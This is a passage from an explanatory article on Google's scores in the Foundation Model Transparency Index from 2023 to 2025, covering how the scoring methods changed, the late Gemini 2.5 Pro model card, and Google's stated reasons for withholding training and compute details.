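
Google was in fifth place with 40 points, between Stability AI with 47 and Anthropic with 36. To overtake Stability AI, Google would have had to gain eight points by challenging about as many scores as the other companies did and winning almost all of those challenges.

In July 2023, Google and other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included reporting publicly on new models' capabilities and limitations. The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, and the text listed PaLM 2 among the released models. PaLM 2's low score is therefore not evidence that Google broke these commitments.

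### The 2024 report on Gemini 1.0 Ultra

The second edition of the index, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), was published in May 2024. It used the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each point, but the companies now gathered the evidence. The researchers asked 19 developers to choose a flagship model and write a transparency report that answered every indicator, and 14 agreed. Google reported on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a newer model that could take in text, images, audio and video.

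Unlike in 2023, companies could include information they had never published, because the researchers planned to make the reports public. They could also now add to their answers after seeing their draft scores, during several weeks of emails and video calls.

Google's score rose from 40 to 47, while the average rose from 37 to 58. Google came twelfth out of 14, ahead of only Amazon and Adept.

| Subdomain (indicators) | PaLM 2, 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2024 |
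|---|---|---|
| Data (10) | 2 | 0 |
| Data Labor (7) | 0 | 2 |
| Model Basics (6) | 4 | 5 |
| Model Access (3) | 1 | 2 |
| Risks (7) | 2 | 3 |
| Distribution (7) | 5 | 4 |
| Usage Policy (5) | 3 | 5 |
| Feedback (3) | 1 | 2 |
| Impact (7) | 1 | 2 |
| The other 14 subdomains (45) | 21 | 22 |
| **Total (100)** | **40** | **47** |

Google again earned 6 of the 32 upstream points, but only 3 were the same as before. It gained points for disclosing its use of human labor, labor protections and model objectives. It lost the points for data curation, data augmentation and additional dependencies, which left it with no points for data.

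Google also said it was committed to paying data workers above the "local living wage", but the researchers didn't give it the point for wages. The phrase doesn't specify an amount, and living wages differ between countries, so readers can't work out what anyone earned. Several companies gave similar assurances, but among those that said they used outside data workers, only Stability AI disclosed the wages. Bommasani and colleagues still think companies should publish details that don't earn a point, since someone may find them useful.

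The remaining 41 points came from the model and downstream domains, where Google had earned 34 for PaLM 2. It made its largest gain in Usage Policy, where it earned full marks with two new points for explaining how it enforces its rules and how users can appeal. Google also earned a second point for model access, which must have been for its procedure for granting access, because the only other point available required releasing the weights.

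The eight developers that took part in both editions gained 19 points on average, while Google gained seven. AI21 Labs, Hugging Face and Amazon raised that average by gaining 111 points between them. The other five, including Google, averaged about eight, so Google's improvement was fairly typical of that group.

### How far the 2023 and 2024 scores are comparable

The 2024 index used the same indicators, but Google had switched models and the researchers had changed how they collected evidence, so its score isn't a direct measure of Google's progress.

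AI21 Labs's scores show how much the second change could matter. The company was scored on the same model, Jurassic-2, in both 2023 and 2024, and its score rose from 25 to 75. About half of its 2024 points came from information it had not previously made public. Across all 14 developers, new information added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44, only seven points above the 2023 average, which covered a different set of companies.

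The new method could also lower a score. In 2023 the researchers sometimes found evidence in a company's documents that the company didn't think was enough for a point. In 2024 they took the reports at face value and gave a zero for any disclosure a company didn't explicitly claim. Google may have lost its points for data curation and augmentation this way, or it may have published less about Gemini's data than about PaLM 2's.

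Every company disclosed something new in 2024, so at least part of Google's seven-point gain probably reflects more public information. The score can't show how much Google would have disclosed without being sent a list of questions.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Fortune (2025) reported that Google made further commitments at an AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses and to be transparent about its risk assessments. By April 2025, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, without a model card. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the model had undergone testing before its release.

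Google then published a six-page card. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". It also said it would release a more detailed technical report when it made the final version of the model widely available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and its lateness worrying. Google eventually published the technical report and quoted from it in its answers for the next edition of the index.

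### The 2025 report on Gemini 2.5

The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, came out in December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies, but only seven agreed to write reports, half as many as the year before. Google was one of the seven. The researchers wrote reports for six other companies from public information.

Google scored 41 points for Gemini 2.5 in the 2025 index and came fifth out of 13 companies. Of the six companies in all three editions, Google had the smallest change in score between 2023 and 2025.

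| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| **Google** | **40** | **47** | **41** |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| *Mean of all developers scored* | *37* | *58* | *41* |

(One passage in the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28. The scores in this table match the changes that Wan and colleagues report from year to year.)

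Google's 41 is not directly comparable with PaLM 2's 40, because only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. They also made some requirements stricter. In 2023 a developer could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimized for in post-training, the later stages of training that adapt a model for use. To earn a point for reproducible evaluations, it now had to publish the code and prompts it used.

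These changes affected Google's scores. In 2023 it earned four of six points for PaLM 2's basic properties, including one for disclosing the kinds of input and one for the kinds of output. The 2025 edition combined input, output, size, components and architecture into a single indicator, and a developer had to disclose all five to earn the point. Google earned none of the four points for information about Gemini 2.5 itself. Its score for capabilities fell from four out of five to one out of four. Neither drop proves that Google had become more secretive.

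Other changes made points easier to earn. The researchers asked for only the five largest sources of each kind of data, while the earlier indicators had covered every source. A company that rented its computing power could earn a point on energy use by saying that it lacked the figures and naming the supplier that had them. This option did not apply to Google, which trains its models on its own hardware.

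Google's subdomain scores add up to 8 of 34 points upstream, 13 of 30 for the model and 20 of 36 downstream. It earned seven of the eight points for how it releases models and all five for measures to reduce risks in products built on them. It earned nothing for the size and composition of its training data or for information on how people use the model.

Google may have lost another point because its model card was late. To earn the point for evaluating risks, a developer had to test the model before release and publish the results at the same time as the model. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned it.

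Google's position relative to other companies is a better guide than its raw score, though still a rough one. Google scored three points above the average in 2023, 11 below it in 2024 and almost exactly the average in 2025. But companies that didn't write their own reports lowered the 2025 average, scoring about half as much as those that did. The seven that wrote their own averaged 54, well above Google's 41. Anthropic left its report to the researchers, though it discussed the results with them at length, and still scored five points higher than Google.

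Kevin Klyman, one of the paper's lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that they had finalized all the scores before then, that Klyman was not involved afterward, and that Bommasani reviewed his contributions. Their timeline is less clear, since it puts finalizing the scores in a stage that ran from September to December. Google is also an industry partner of the Stanford center that publishes the index, as is IBM, which came first with 95 points. The researchers say these partnerships did not affect the results.

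### Google's reasons for withholding information

In its 2025 answers, Google acknowledged that it did not publish the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and in some cases it gave a specific reason. It missed 59 points in all, so for roughly half of them it must have given some other answer that the researchers found insufficient.

Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* sets out Google's answers beside the scores. Google listed kinds of training data but introduced the list with "for example", so the researchers could not tell whether it was complete and gave no point. Google also repeated its language about a local living wage, still without a figure, and again received no point. It received one point for naming its web crawlers and explaining how website owners can opt out of having their pages used to train Gemini, and another for disclosing that it had used earlier and current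 Gemini models to generate training data.

Google's main reason for withholding details of its training data was security. It argued that attackers could use them to insert harmful material into the data or extract private information. This is plausible for a list of websites, since someone who knew which sites Google relied on could plant text there. It is much less plausible for the amount of data, which the index required to only one significant figure. Google gave no reason on that indicator, answering only "We do not disclose this." Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer earned the point.

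Google also earned a point for describing how it protects Gemini's weights from theft. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that Google accepts a company can publish some information about its security without weakening that security.

Google argued that exact figures for computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", especially in combination with the number of parameters and a summary of the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so anyone who knows two of the three quantities (total operations, parameters and tokens) can estimate the third. Google therefore has a reasonable argument against publishing two of them, but a weaker one against publishing just one. It published none of the three for Gemini 2.5.

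Google said it did not report environmental impact because the industry has no standard method for measuring it. Meta still published an estimate of 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions from training Llama 4. Without a standard, a developer could explain how it calculated its figure. Google also described the cost of building Gemini as highly confidential business information, and only IBM and Writer disclosed their costs.

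Google may have less choice in future about disclosing its training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data they train on, and regulators could impose penalties from August 2026. Google has signed the code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the law. Wan and colleagues designed their data indicators to match the EU's template for these summaries and expected the requirement to raise scores from the 2026 edition onward.
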